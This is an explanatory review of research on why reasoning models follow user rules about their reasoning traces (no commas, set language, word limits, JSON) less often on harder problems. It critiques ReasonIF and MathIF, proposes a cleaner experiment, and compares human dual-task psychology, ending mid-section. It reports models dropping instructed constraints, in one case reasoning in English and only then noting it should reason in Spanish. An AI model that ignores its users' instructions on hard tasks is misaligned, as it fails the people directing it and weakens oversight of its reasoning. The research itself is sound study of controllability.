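# Why constraints on reasoning erode as problem difficulty rises

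## What a constraint on reasoning is

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. A constraint on reasoning is a rule the user sets for those steps, such as writing them in a certain language, keeping them to a certain length, avoiding a certain shortcut, or ending with a check. Reasoning models often break such rules, and they do so more often on hard problems than on easy ones.

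"Reason without commas" is a constraint on reasoning. It is easy to follow on a primary-school sum such as 10 + 5, since "ten and five make fifteen" needs no comma. The rule keeps the same wording and meaning when it is applied to an olympiad-style problem, such as finding the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. A model that follows the rule on the sum but breaks it on the equation is a minimal example of the erosion.

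### The trace and the answer

A reasoning model's output has two parts, a reasoning trace and a main response. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 300 test questions that each come with one rule about reasoning, defines the trace as the text between the special markers that open and close the model's thinking. The main response is everything after the trace, including the final answer. The software developer Armin Ronacher points out that the model writes ordinary text into a scratchpad, and a program routes that text to a separate place. The model produces the text of the trace and the text of the answer by the same process.

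*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on one of the first reasoning models, includes part of a trace for the equation above. The model squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and arrives at a fourth-degree equation. It then writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts over from the original equation. No one had told the model to avoid commas, and it uses them throughout, including after "First" and "Next" and between the first two waits.

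A tidier route is to set y = √(a + x), so that y² = a + x and x² = a − y. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives y² − x² = x + y. Cancelling x + y leaves y = x + 1, and the only solution is x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. Even this route takes a substitution, a subtraction and a cancellation, which writers tend to set off with commas in English, whereas the sum 10 + 5 has no such steps.

Outsiders cannot always read the trace. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide describes the reasoning tokens as internal, and Anthropic hides the thinking text by default on its Claude 5 and later models but gives developers a summary if they ask for one. A summary can't show whether the trace followed a rule about commas, because it has its own punctuation. Kwon and colleagues therefore tested only models with open weights, which anyone can download and run to see the full trace.

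### Two ways of training a reasoning model

Developers shape the trace mainly by two methods. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on example prompts and responses until it tends to reproduce the responses. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter gives the example "What is the capital of France?" A model without this training might continue with more questions about capitals, because lists of questions are common in text, whereas a fine-tuned model answers that the capital is Paris. If the example responses include reasoning traces, the model learns to write traces with similar punctuation, phrasing and logic.

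The other method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. The developers supply problems and an automatic check, and the model works out how to solve them. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, summarises the procedure as a repeated cycle of sampling several answers to each question and adjusting the model towards the correct ones.

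In Lambert's worked example, the problem is to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The sample response lists the primes, adds them one by one and puts 77 in a box. A short program compares the boxed number with the right answer and gives a reward of 1. The response contains thirteen commas, but the reward would still have been 1 if the prompt had forbidden commas, because the program checks only the boxed number.

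Developers can add other requirements to the check. *Tulu 3* used the same method on instructions that a program can verify, so following a rule can earn a reward just as a correct sum can. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and the use of the thinking markers, and deliberately placed no limits on what the model wrote between them. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses grew steadily longer, and they also mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 itself went through further stages, including supervised fine-tuning on readable traces and an extra reward for the share of words in the trace that belonged to the target language. That reward trained a constraint on reasoning directly, and the developers wanted the constraint for the sake of readers.

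### Trace, answer and action

The instruction "reason without commas" applies only to a model's trace, and "answer without commas" applies only to its answer. Models follow rules about the trace much less often. When Kwon and colleagues gave six open models the same questions and rules, compliance averaged 15.6% when the rules applied to the trace and 57.3% when they applied to reasoning written out in the main response. Models can break rules about the trace even on easy questions. When the researchers told DeepSeek-R1 to reason about 10 + 5 in fewer than five words, it correctly answered 15 but began its trace with a sentence restating the instruction, which exceeded the limit.

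Sometimes a model follows the rule in the wrong place. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) reports a small test in which models had to begin their thinking with the sentence "I am a large language model." while solving 198 graduate-level science questions. Only two of the models did so even slightly more than half the time. Others, including Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B, put the sentence at the start of the answer instead. The instruction evidently affected what these models wrote, so breaking a rule in the trace doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to process it.

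The opposite slip also occurs. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen et al., 2026) describes a model that must reason in Chinese and answer in English. It starts reasoning in English, switches to Chinese after a series of small corrections, and then gives its answer in Chinese too.

Constraints on reasoning differ from rules on actions, which govern what an AI agent (a model that can use tools or operate software) does in the world, such as which files it deletes or which messages it sends. An agent told never to enter a certain cell of a grid keeps the rule if its reasoning trace considers entering the cell but it stays out, and breaks the rule if it enters, even if the trace never mentions the cell. Many safety rules for agents concern actions, so findings about commas and capital letters in reasoning apply to them only by analogy.

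### Kinds of rule

There are several kinds of constraints on reasoning, and they differ in when a model can break them. The examples here are based on the rules Kwon and colleagues used.

| Kind of rule | Example | When the model can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Use no commas while reasoning | At every word |
| Deferred rule | End the reasoning with a set phrase stating that an AI produced it | Once, at the end |
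| Format rule | Write the reasoning as JSON, a notation of labelled fields that programs can read | At the opening, at the close and in any field between |
| Language rule | Reason only in Chinese | At every word |
| Length limit | Reason in fewer than 80 words | From the 80th word on |

*VeryTrace* (2026), a proposal for checking reasoning by computer, defines the contrast between prohibitions and deferred rules exactly. It treats a trace as a series of states, one after each step, and a rule as a test that each state passes or fails. An invariant constraint, such as "no commas", must hold at every state, while a goal constraint, such as "end with this phrase", must hold only at the final one. A length limit fits either definition, because a word count never goes down.

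In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) tested how well models follow rules about their visible responses when extra tasks are added to the prompt. Prohibitions held up well, and rules about the ending suffered most. Mittal's explanation is that a prohibition can take effect at every token, even though each token is also a chance to break it, whereas a closing phrase is due hundreds of tokens after the instruction. The test had only six prompts for each type of rule, so the figures for single types are rough, and rules on the reasoning trace may behave differently.

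Researchers usually report a compliance rate, the share of responses that satisfy the rule. A program marks each response as a pass or a fail. If the rule forbids commas, one comma in a trace of five thousand words counts the same as a comma in every sentence. This standard is strict for prohibitions on long traces, and the compliance rate alone doesn't show whether a model broke the rule once or throughout a trace.

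Length limits also have to suit the problem. An 80-word limit is more than enough for 10 + 5 but too short for most competition problems. Kwon and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for each source of questions, chosen so that only a fifth of one model's unconstrained traces stayed under it. A model that ignored the limit and wrote traces of the same lengths would pass about 20% of the time, which gives the score a baseline.

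### Difficulty, length, load and conflict

Moving the comma rule from the sum to the equation changes several things at once, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

A problem's difficulty is how likely a given model is to fail it. Researchers usually measure this by the model's error rate on a set of similar problems, as Kwon and colleagues did with five sources ranging from primary-school arithmetic to competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Because difficulty depends on the model as well as the problem, the same equation can be hard for a small model and easy for a large one.

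Harder problems often come with longer reasoning traces. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models had to follow a path through a picture of dots. As the dots became denser, the models wrote more reasoning and corrected themselves more often, even when the prompt gave explicit instructions for tracing the path. But an easy problem can also need a long trace, such as adding forty single-digit numbers one at a time. Trace length also depends on settings such as the effort level that Anthropic lets developers choose for Claude. The same simple question may get no thinking at the low setting and some at the highest.

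Load is the number of demands a model must meet at once. Five easy sums in one prompt make a heavier load than one, although no single sum is harder. Mittal varied the load by adding one, three or five primary-school word problems to a request that already had a formatting rule. *TriggerBench* (2026) tests whether models give a reminder when a situation calls for one. In its "overloaded" versions, other tasks arrive just when the reminder is due.

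Experiments do not always separate load from difficulty. Mittal also ranks trivia questions, multiple-choice questions and arithmetic as low, medium and high load, but these tasks differ in the kind of thinking they need, and probably in difficulty, more than in the number of demands. Mittal calls the ranking operational and does not claim it is a true scale of mental effort. The series from one to five problems isolates load better, though it also lengthens the response.

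A constraint conflicts with a problem when following it makes the right answer harder to reach. A five-word limit on reasoning about the equation clearly does this, at least for a model that needs written steps to solve it. DeepSeek measured a milder conflict when rewarding a model for keeping its trace in one language slightly lowered its performance. A ban on commas seldom conflicts with arithmetic, since a full stop or the word "and" can replace a comma, but it is more likely to conflict with a problem about coordinates, because a point such as (3, 4) is usually written with a comma.

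Load and conflict need different remedies. Removing four of the five sums reduces the load. A conflict remains even when the model has capacity to spare, because satisfying one side means giving up something on the other. Mittal similarly distinguishes failures that come from resolving a clash of instructions from what he calls forgetting, in which the model drops a rule that nothing opposed.

On the olympiad problem, all four tend to rise together. The model is more likely to fail, writes more, has more intermediate results to track, and has more places where the natural wording or notation contains a comma. A fall in compliance on such problems therefore fits several explanations equally well.

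### Four possible causes

The simplest explanation for why constraints erode on harder problems is length. Harder problems produce longer reasoning traces, and each extra sentence is another chance to break a rule such as "use no commas". If length is the only cause, a model should follow the rule equally well on hard and easy problems when the traces are equally long.

According to the capacity account, following the rule and solving the problem draw on the same limited resource. A hard problem leaves too little of it for the rule, even if the rule and the answer do not conflict.

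According to the priority account, the model could follow the constraint but prioritizes reaching an answer when the two conflict. Hard problems create more of these conflicts, so the model breaks the constraint more often.

According to the training-signal account, rules about reasoning are weak because training rewarded correct answers and seldom or never rewarded following such rules. Kwon and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the low compliance they found, citing large-scale reinforcement learning done with little attention to the reasoning traces.

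These explanations are compatible. Training that rewards only answers could teach a model to put answers first, and a model with too little capacity will probably also write longer traces.

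## How far compliance falls on harder problems

Models follow rules much less often on hard problems than on easy ones, but the clearest figures are for rules about the answer rather than the trace. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave 23 reasoning models mathematics problems with one, two or three rules each. On average, the models satisfied every rule in 39.5% of responses to primary-school problems and 16.7% of responses to AIME problems. The main evidence on rules about the trace comes from ReasonIF, where Kwon and colleagues found that models followed the rule more often on the question sets they were better at solving.

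Neither test isolates difficulty, because the harder question sets also differ from the easier ones in subject, notation and how much the models write.

### How ReasonIF works

The 300 questions in ReasonIF come from five existing sets. The easier ones are 53 primary-school arithmetic word problems from GSM8K and 59 multiple-choice school science questions from ARC-Challenge. The harder ones are 54 problems from AMC, an American mathematics competition, 61 from AIME, the next stage of the same competition, and 73 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond.

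Kwon and colleagues paired each question with one rule, drawn at random from six types: reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, use JSON, use only capital letters, or use no commas. In one pairing, a model must avoid commas while working out what a shopper paid for a pair of shoes. The shopper started with $200, bought five other items at listed prices and has $16 left. The problem is easy, but a natural solution lists the prices, which English writers usually separate with commas.

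The compliance rate is an average over the questions:

compliance rate = (1/n) × Σ g(ruleᵢ, outputᵢ)

Here n is the number of questions, and g equals 1 if output i satisfies rule i and 0 if it doesn't. For most rules, a simple program computes g by searching for exact phrases or patterns. For the language rule, the researchers used an automatic language identifier.

The experiment covered six open models with 14 billion to 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Each model answered the questions twice, first with the rule applied to its trace, then with a prompt to write its reasoning between two tags in the main response and apply the rule there. These runs produced the averages of 15.6% and 57.3% in the previous section. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had the highest compliance in both conditions, with 25.0% in the trace and 78.7% in the main response.

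Compliance varied widely by rule. Every model followed the language rule in more than 27% of its traces, and DeepSeek-R1 followed it in all of them. No model followed the JSON rule or the capital-letters rule in any trace. But GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, followed the JSON rule in 75% of its main responses, so it was able to write the format.

Together AI's post *Large Reasoning Models Fail to Follow Instructions During Reasoning* (2025) includes a typical failure. The models had to reason in Spanish to find the acute angle between two lines with slopes 2 and 1/3. GPT-OSS-120B's trace works out in English that the angle is 45° and only then mentions that the reasoning should be in Spanish. It ends with "Let's produce Spanish reasoning then final answer." Another model, GLM-4.5-Air, reasoned in Spanish as required.

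Compliance hardly changed when Kwon and colleagues gave three models a second prompt that named the tags enclosing the trace. Unclear instructions about which part of the output counts as reasoning therefore seem unlikely to explain the failures.

### The correlation with difficulty

To study difficulty, the researchers calculated each model's accuracy and trace compliance on each of the five question sets, then computed the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means the five points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relation. The average correlation over the six models was 0.784.

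Harder sets also produce longer traces, so Kwon and colleagues repeated the calculation as a partial correlation that adjusts for length. This method subtracts from accuracy and compliance the values that a linear relation with trace length predicts for each, then correlates what remains.

| Model | Correlation between accuracy and trace compliance | After adjusting for trace length |
|---|---|---|
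| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.928 | 0.925 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.863 | 0.335 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.768 | 0.790 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.768 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.387 | 0.101 |

After accounting for length, all six correlations stay positive, but their average drops to 0.62. Kwon and colleagues conclude that their claim still holds. That conclusion is fair for three of the models, whose correlations barely change, but most of the correlation disappears for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, the two largest models in the test.

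The figures are also much less certain than their three decimal places suggest. With only five points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only two of the six do. If the adjusted figures use the same five points, the threshold rises to 0.95, and only GPT-OSS-20B exceeds it. The correlations for all six models have the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect. But the models all answered the same questions with the same rules attached, so any chance pattern in how the rules were paired with the questions would affect all six.

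Random assignment gives question sets the same mix of rules only on average, not in every case as Kwon and colleagues argue. The 53 GSM8K questions should include about nine language rules, but six or twelve would not be unusual. Since DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, three extra language rules could raise its GSM8K score by almost six percentage points even if difficulty had no effect.

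Another problem is that no model followed the JSON and capital-letter rules, which account for 90 of the 300 questions. Compliance with these rules was already zero on the easy sets and could not fall on the hard ones, so these questions cannot show whether difficulty affects compliance. (Together AI's post reports a few per cent for the best model instead of zero, which makes little difference.) GPT-OSS-20B also never wrote the disclaimer, which leaves 161 questions on which its compliance could vary. It complied in 11% of its traces overall, or about 33. The highest correlation in the table therefore depends on how about 33 successes happened to be distributed across five question sets.

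Using accuracy to measure difficulty is reasonable, and it matches the definition in the previous section. However, the researchers measured accuracy in the same runs in which the models were supposed to follow a rule. Rules can lower accuracy, as Fu and colleagues found for most of their models. Accuracy from separate runs without rules would be a cleaner measure.

Unfinished outputs can also create an artificial link between accuracy and compliance. Kwon and colleagues stopped each output at 16,384 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A model that reaches the limit mid-trace gives no answer and writes no closing disclaimer, so both scores fall, and this is more likely on hard problems. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) documents how hard items exhaust a token limit. On items beyond a model's capacity, the median trace length was about 2,100 tokens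 for correct answers, about 2,700 for wrong numbers, and about 6,400 for traces that returned no number, nearly all of which ended at the limit.

The word limits may also contribute to the fall in compliance. Kwon and colleagues based them on the traces of GPT-OSS-120B, which usually wrote the least of the six models. For a competition problem about palindromic numbers, the limit was 860 words. A model that usually writes more than GPT-OSS-120B has to shorten its trace more to comply. If the difference in length between the models grows on hard problems, the limits are also stricter there.

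Finally, a correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. A correlation of 0.99 could go with a fall of five percentage points or fifty. The average correlation of 0.784 is therefore evidence that trace compliance and accuracy tend to fall together, but it doesn't measure how far compliance falls.

### Rules about the answer

Compliance in the main response also falls with difficulty. Qwen3-235B's compliance was 69.8 percentage points higher in the main response than in the trace on GSM8K, but only 26.2 points higher on AIME. Together AI's post describes trace compliance as declining from GSM8K to AIME, so compliance in the main response must have dropped by at least 43.6 points, the difference between the two gaps.

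That fall is larger, in percentage points, than any possible fall in the trace. Compliance in the main response can't exceed 100%, so a gap of 69.8 points means that trace compliance on GSM8K was at most 30.2%. Kwon and colleagues report that the gap was wider on the easier sets for the other models too, which suggests a similar pattern. Compliance therefore erodes in the main response as well, and an explanation that applies only to hidden reasoning would miss part of the erosion.

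The token limit also complicates this comparison. In the second run, a model wrote its usual trace and then had to write out its reasoning again in the main response. If a hard problem used up all the tokens during the trace, the model would fail the rule because it had none left for the response, where it could have followed it.

Fu and colleagues' test, MathIF, covers rules about the answer in more detail. Its 420 problems consist of 90 each from GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva and Olympiad, plus all 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. MATH-500 and Olympiad are sets of competition problems, and Minerva contains university-level quantitative questions. The 15 rules concern length, vocabulary and language, format, and how the response begins or ends. A model might have to write exactly three bullet points, put its response in double quotation marks, or repeat the request before answering.

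A third of the items carry one rule, a third carry two and a third carry three. Fu and colleagues removed incompatible combinations and checked by hand that the rules did not contradict the problems. They use two scores. For an item with n rules, let Iₖ be 1 if the response satisfies rule k and 0 otherwise:

strict score = I₁ × I₂ × … × Iₙ

lenient score = (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ) / n

A response that satisfies two of its three rules scores 0 on the strict measure and 0.67 on the lenient one. The best model overall, Qwen3-14B, scored 50.71% on the strict measure.

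The table gives strict scores by question set, averaged over all 23 models and for four individual models.

| Question set | Mean of 23 models | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | OlympicCoder-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39.5% | 73.3% | 71.1% | 36.7% | 13.3% |
| Minerva | 31.6% | 52.2% | 63.3% | 37.8% | 11.1% |
| MATH-500 | 25.3% | 40.0% | 53.3% | 36.7% | 14.4% |
| Olympiad | 20.2% | 26.7% | 35.6% | 31.1% | 13.3% |
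| AIME | 16.7% | 18.3% | 20.0% | 38.3% | 16.7% |

Twenty of the 23 models complied less on AIME than on GSM8K. Qwen3-32B's compliance fell the most, by 55 points. The average lenient score also fell, from 58.6% to 35.3%, so the strict measure isn't responsible for the decline.

The three exceptions improved slightly. Two of them, the Open-Reasoner-Zero models, followed so few rules on easy problems that their compliance could hardly fall. But OlympicCoder-32B, a model for competition programming, satisfied every rule on more than a third of the GSM8K items and did just as well on AIME. Compliance evidently doesn't have to fall as problems get harder, at least for rules about the answer.

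### What MathIF checks

The scoring script in the *MathIF* repository on GitHub normally tests only the text after the marker that closes the trace, although many of MathIF's rules refer to the "entire response", which might seem to include the trace. The script also extracts the trace but never applies a rule to it. A model could therefore use commas in its trace and still pass the rule against commas, provided its answer had none.

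If an output has no closing marker, however, the script tests the whole output as if it were the response. Fu and colleagues used the same limit of 16,384 tokens as Kwon and colleagues, and a model that reaches the limit before finishing its trace never writes the marker. An unfinished trace will probably contain commas and capital letters, and it won't end with the phrase the user asked for. Some of the decline between GSM8K and AIME may therefore come from unfinished traces rather than from answers that broke a rule. Anyone with the saved outputs could measure how much by excluding those without a closing marker.

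Compliance also does not always match difficulty. In a separate measurement of accuracy, Fu and colleagues found that the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 23.2% of Minerva problems, 40.3% of Olympiad problems and about 25% of AIME problems, so Minerva was harder for it than Olympiad and about as hard as AIME. Twenty versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models also did worse on Minerva than on Olympiad. Yet the 23 models in the main test followed the rules on 31.6% of Minerva problems, compared with 20.2% of Olympiad problems and 16.7% of AIME problems.

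If error rates alone determined compliance, Minerva should have been near the bottom of the table. Strict answer matching may make Minerva look harder than it is. Models may also fail its questions because they lack some piece of knowledge, without first writing a long derivation. In that case, output length might affect compliance more than the likelihood of failure does. Fu and colleagues found that compliance falls as traces get longer, which is consistent with this explanation.

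The mix of rules could also differ between the sets. Each 90-problem set has 30 items with two rules, enough to use each of MathIF's 30 pairs once, but AIME has only 20 such items, so it can't include every pair. Even small differences in the mix are worth checking because some rules are much harder for models than others. In ReasonIF's traces, every model scored zero on two rules and above 27% on the language rule.

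The decline in MathIF is real despite these weaknesses. Compliance fell by 23 points across 23 models, with most models declining and several losing more than 40 points, which is too much to attribute to chance in a few items. But difficulty wasn't the only thing that changed between the two kinds of problem. The questions were different, the rules may have been too, and some models may have run out of space to answer.

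### Newer models

Kwon et al. and Fu et al. published in conference proceedings in July 2026 but tested models from 2025 or earlier. Chen, McCarthy et al. (2026) also report, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, that compliance in the reasoning trace tends to fall on harder problems, but they tested this only on Claude models and call the evidence insufficient for a clear conclusion.

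*The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) compared 13 models on 600 business queries, from simple factual questions to problems with several steps. Total rule violations ranged from 660 for GPT-5 to 1,330 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But each total combines easy and hard queries, so it can't show whether the hard ones produced more violations. The rules also covered the tone, format and content of the models' visible answers rather than their reasoning.

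The path-following task in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* comes closest to raising difficulty while holding a rule fixed. The pictures became denser, but the kind of task and the instructions for tracing the path stayed the same. In sparse pictures, models usually followed the connected dots from the starting point, but in dense ones they switched to reconstructing the whole figure from rings, angles or distances from the centre. They did this even when they had written the instructions themselves.

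That looks like a constraint on reasoning weakening as the problem gets harder. However, a dense picture also makes the instruction harder to follow, because the next dot is harder to pick out. A rule against commas doesn't get harder to follow in this way. The models may have abandoned a procedure they could have used, or the procedure may have stopped working for them.

No published study appears to have tested the models in use at the end of 2026 by varying difficulty while holding the rule, the subject and the trace length constant. The size of the effect on these models is therefore unknown, and the percentages from ReasonIF and MathIF should not be used as estimates of it.

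### An experiment that would isolate difficulty

A better experiment would use problems that differ in difficulty and as little else as possible. Researchers could give a model the same problem with and without a hint. For the olympiad-style equation in the previous section, the hint could be to set y = √(a + x). The notation and the form of the answer would stay the same, but the model would no longer have to find the substitution.

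Another option is to generate problems whose complexity can be set in advance. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this approach for studying reasoning, arguing that average accuracy over a fixed collection hides how reasoning changes as complexity increases. Its problems have explicit validity constraints, like a puzzle's rules about legal moves, and breaking one makes the solution wrong. To study erosion, researchers would have to add a separate rule, such as a ban on commas, that doesn't affect whether the solution is right.

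Before adding any rule, the researchers would run each problem many times on each model to measure the error rate and typical trace length. They could then pair problems that produce traces of similar length but have different error rates. A sum of forty single-digit numbers, for example, might take as many words as a competition problem that the model often gets wrong. The researchers could also match the problems on how many commas the model uses in these runs.

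Each problem in a pair should then appear with every rule, which would remove chance differences in which rules each problem gets. A pilot on easy problems could exclude rules that models always or never follow. The token limit would need to be high enough for nearly every trace to finish, and the researchers should report unfinished outputs separately. Applying the same rules to the trace and to the answer would show whether difficulty affects compliance equally in both.

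If compliance were still lower on the harder problem of each pair, neither trace length nor the number of natural places for a comma could explain the difference. If compliance were the same on both problems, difficulty would probably affect it only through factors that usually accompany difficulty, such as trace length.

The experiment would also have to be larger than existing ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in compliance from 30% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 290 independent outputs at each level of difficulty. ReasonIF has 53 to 73 questions in each set, or about ten for each rule.

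## How people divide effort between two tasks

The capacity account takes its central idea from psychology, where researchers have spent more than a century studying how people do two things at once. Doing two tasks together often makes a person slower or less accurate at one of them, which psychologists call dual-task interference. Pashler (1994) reviewed the field in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* and found drastic interference even between many pairs of tasks that are easy and physically compatible, such as pressing a button for a tone while naming a digit.

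Psychologists disagree about why people do worse when they do two tasks at once. The tasks may draw on the same limited supply of mental effort, or people may be able to do certain mental steps only one at a time. The tasks may also disrupt each other because they involve similar material. Any of these could make a person stop following a rule while working on a hard problem.

Most of the experiments use two separate tasks, such as reading a story and writing down dictated words. Following a rule about how to solve a problem is less separate from solving it, because the person follows the rule by solving the problem in a certain way. The theories still apply, but the effects may not be the same size as in the laboratory.

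### Effort and its limits

Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow gave the idea of a limited supply its standard form in a 1975 paper on what limits performance. They counted processing effort, memory capacity and communication channels as resources. A task is resource-limited if more resources would improve performance, and data-limited if they would not because the quality of the information is the limit. Someone listening for a word through static does better by concentrating, but only up to a point, after which only a clearer signal helps.

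Smith's *Course Handout* (2003) reproduces Norman and Bobrow's performance-resource function, a curve that plots performance against the resources a person puts in. Below a certain minimum, the person can't do the task at all. Performance then jumps to a base level and climbs, sometimes with a plateau on the way, until the task becomes data-limited and the curve goes flat. A person on the flat part can withdraw some effort without doing any worse, but withdrawing a little near the minimum can make them fail the task altogether.

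David Navon and Daniel Gopher's technical report *On the Economy of the Human Processing System* extended this to two tasks by comparing a person to a manufacturer making several products. A factory can make more chairs and more tables while it has idle workers, but once they are all busy, it can make more chairs only by making fewer tables.

A trade-off curve shows the best performance a person can reach on one task for each level of performance on the other. To measure it, researchers have people do both tasks together several times, with a different emphasis each time. *Division of attention* describes the resulting plot of performance on one task against performance on the other, with a point for each emphasis.

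### A worked example

Suppose a person has 100 units of effort and must solve problems aloud without ever saying the word "so". If the person puts 10 units or fewer into following this rule, they always break it. Between 10 and 30 units, the chance of keeping it rises steadily from 0% to 100%, where it stays.

On an easy sum, each unit of effort adds two percentage points of accuracy, so 50 units are enough for 100%. A person with 100 units can spend 50 on the sum and 30 on the rule and have 20 left. On a hard problem, each unit adds only 0.8 points, so even all 100 units give 80%, and any effort spent on the rule lowers accuracy.

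| Effort on the hard problem | Effort on the rule | Correct answers | Rule kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 80% | 0% |
| 90 | 10 | 72% | 0% |
| 80 | 20 | 64% | 50% |
| 70 | 30 | 56% | 100% |

The rule's difficulty hasn't changed, but following it now lowers accuracy by 24 points. A half-hearted attempt is the worst choice, because the 90–10 split lowers accuracy by 8 points without any benefit.

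Whether the person keeps the rule on the hard sum depends on what each outcome is worth. If a correct answer earns 10 points and a kept rule earns 1, ignoring the rule earns 8 points on average and keeping it earns 6.6. If a kept rule earns 3 points, keeping it averages 8.6 and is the better choice. The two choices are equal when a kept rule earns 2.4 points. On the easy sum, the person can keep the rule and still answer correctly, whatever the point values.

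In this example, limited capacity creates the trade-off, and the person's priorities determine which task suffers. Knowing only that the person broke the rule on hard problems isn't enough to tell how much each factor contributed. The same is true of capacity and priorities in reasoning models.

### One choice at a time

Pashler doubts that people divide effort this smoothly. He argues that certain mental steps, especially choosing a response and retrieving something from memory, occupy a mechanism called the central bottleneck, which serves only one task at a time. His main evidence comes from experiments on the psychological refractory period.

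In a typical two-task experiment, a person hears a tone and presses one of two buttons according to its pitch. A moment later, some digits appear on a screen, and the person names the highest. The experimenter asks for quick responses to both, usually with priority for the tone, and times each response from when its own signal starts. The gap between the tone and the digits varies across trials, for instance from 50 to 500 milliseconds.

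People usually respond to the tone in about the same time at every gap, but they respond to the digits more slowly as the gap shrinks, often by hundreds of milliseconds. If they hear the tone but don't have to respond to it, the delay almost disappears, so the sound itself doesn't cause it.

A bottleneck in choosing responses would produce this pattern. Suppose each task takes 100 milliseconds to perceive the signal, 200 to choose the response and 100 to carry it out, or 400 in total. If the digits appear 50 milliseconds after the tone, the person has perceived them 150 milliseconds after the tone but is still choosing a button until 300. Naming the digit then takes 550 milliseconds instead of 400. With a gap of 200 milliseconds, there is no wait. Below 200, each millisecond cut from the gap adds a millisecond to the response time, and experiments often find a slope close to this.

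The model also predicts that if dimmer digits take 50 milliseconds longer to perceive, the response to them will be no later when the gap is short, because the extra time falls within the wait. Pashler compares this to filling out a deposit slip slowly while the bank's only teller serves someone else. Making the choice of response harder, however, should delay the response by the full extra time at every gap.

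Experiments have confirmed both predictions. In one by McCann and Johnston, scrambling which key went with which shape slowed the second response by about 60 milliseconds, whatever the gap. Carrying out a response delays the other task much less. When Pashler and Christian had people press three keys instead of one for the first task, they took 489 milliseconds longer to finish the sequence but responded to the other task only 64 milliseconds later.

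A smooth trade-off curve doesn't rule out a bottleneck, because people could produce the curve by switching between tasks and varying how long each one uses the bottlenecked mechanism. Pashler points out that if a plumber spends the morning at Jane's house and the afternoon at John's, it is misleading to say that Jane and John shared a plumber all day.

Pashler tested whether people can share capacity between two tasks by asking them to give both equal weight. If they could, both responses should have been somewhat late when the signals arrived together. Instead, most people finished one task well before the other, and the rest held back the earlier response and gave both together. Pashler accepts that one such study can't rule out sharing in general.

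A bottleneck alone delays people's responses without making them forget a rule, but the delay can still make them break a rule that must be applied in time. For example, a speaker who must avoid the word "so" has to catch it before saying it. If the mechanism is busy with the problem at that moment, the check comes too late to stop the word.

Remembering a rule may interfere only slightly with another task. When people hold a short list in memory during a quick task, they usually retain the list and respond only slightly more slowly. Pashler thinks the list slows them because they prepare less well for the task. But people sometimes fail to act on a rule they can repeat, which psychologists call goal neglect.

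### Several resources, or several queues

Some pairs of tasks interfere with each other much more than others, which is hard to explain if all tasks draw on a single supply of effort. In *On the economy of the human-processing system* (1979), Navon and Gopher therefore proposed several mechanisms, each with its own capacity. Under their proposal, people can do two demanding tasks well at the same time if the tasks draw on different mechanisms.

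Christopher Wickens turned this idea into a practical model, whose history he recounts in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008). The model distinguishes tasks by whether they involve perceiving and thinking or responding, whether they use sight or hearing, and whether the information is verbal or spatial. For vision, it also separates the focused sight people use to read from the wider sight that guides movement. The more two tasks overlap, the more interference the model predicts. A driver should therefore cope better with spoken directions than with a printed map. By the same logic, people should find it harder to follow a rule about words while solving a hard problem in words than while solving an equally hard one about shapes.

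In *Threaded Cognition*, Salvucci and Taatgen (2008) describe the mind as a set of resources that can work in parallel, though each handles only one request at a time. They compare it to a cook with several orders. Fish can bake in the oven while pasta boils on the stove, but a cake has to wait until the oven is free. The cook is also a bottleneck, since two pots may need attention at the same moment. In the theory, the oven and stove correspond to resources such as vision, hearing, movement and memory retrieval. The cook corresponds to a central resource that takes about 50 milliseconds to start each new step.

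In Salvucci and Taatgen's theory, each task is a "thread" that takes a resource as soon as it needs one and releases it when finished. If two threads want the central resource at once, the one whose last step was longer ago goes first. No supervisor allocates effort. These rules are specific enough to simulate, so Salvucci and Taatgen could combine separate models of two tasks and predict how people would perform when doing both at once.

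Under the default settings, threads take turns, so a hard problem should slow down the checking of a rule but never stop it completely. If a person stopped checking altogether, there would have to be another cause, such as having dropped the goal. Salvucci and Taatgen do allow for extra threads that plan and set priorities. These could explain why a person stopped checking, but they make it harder to predict when that will happen.

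### What practice changes

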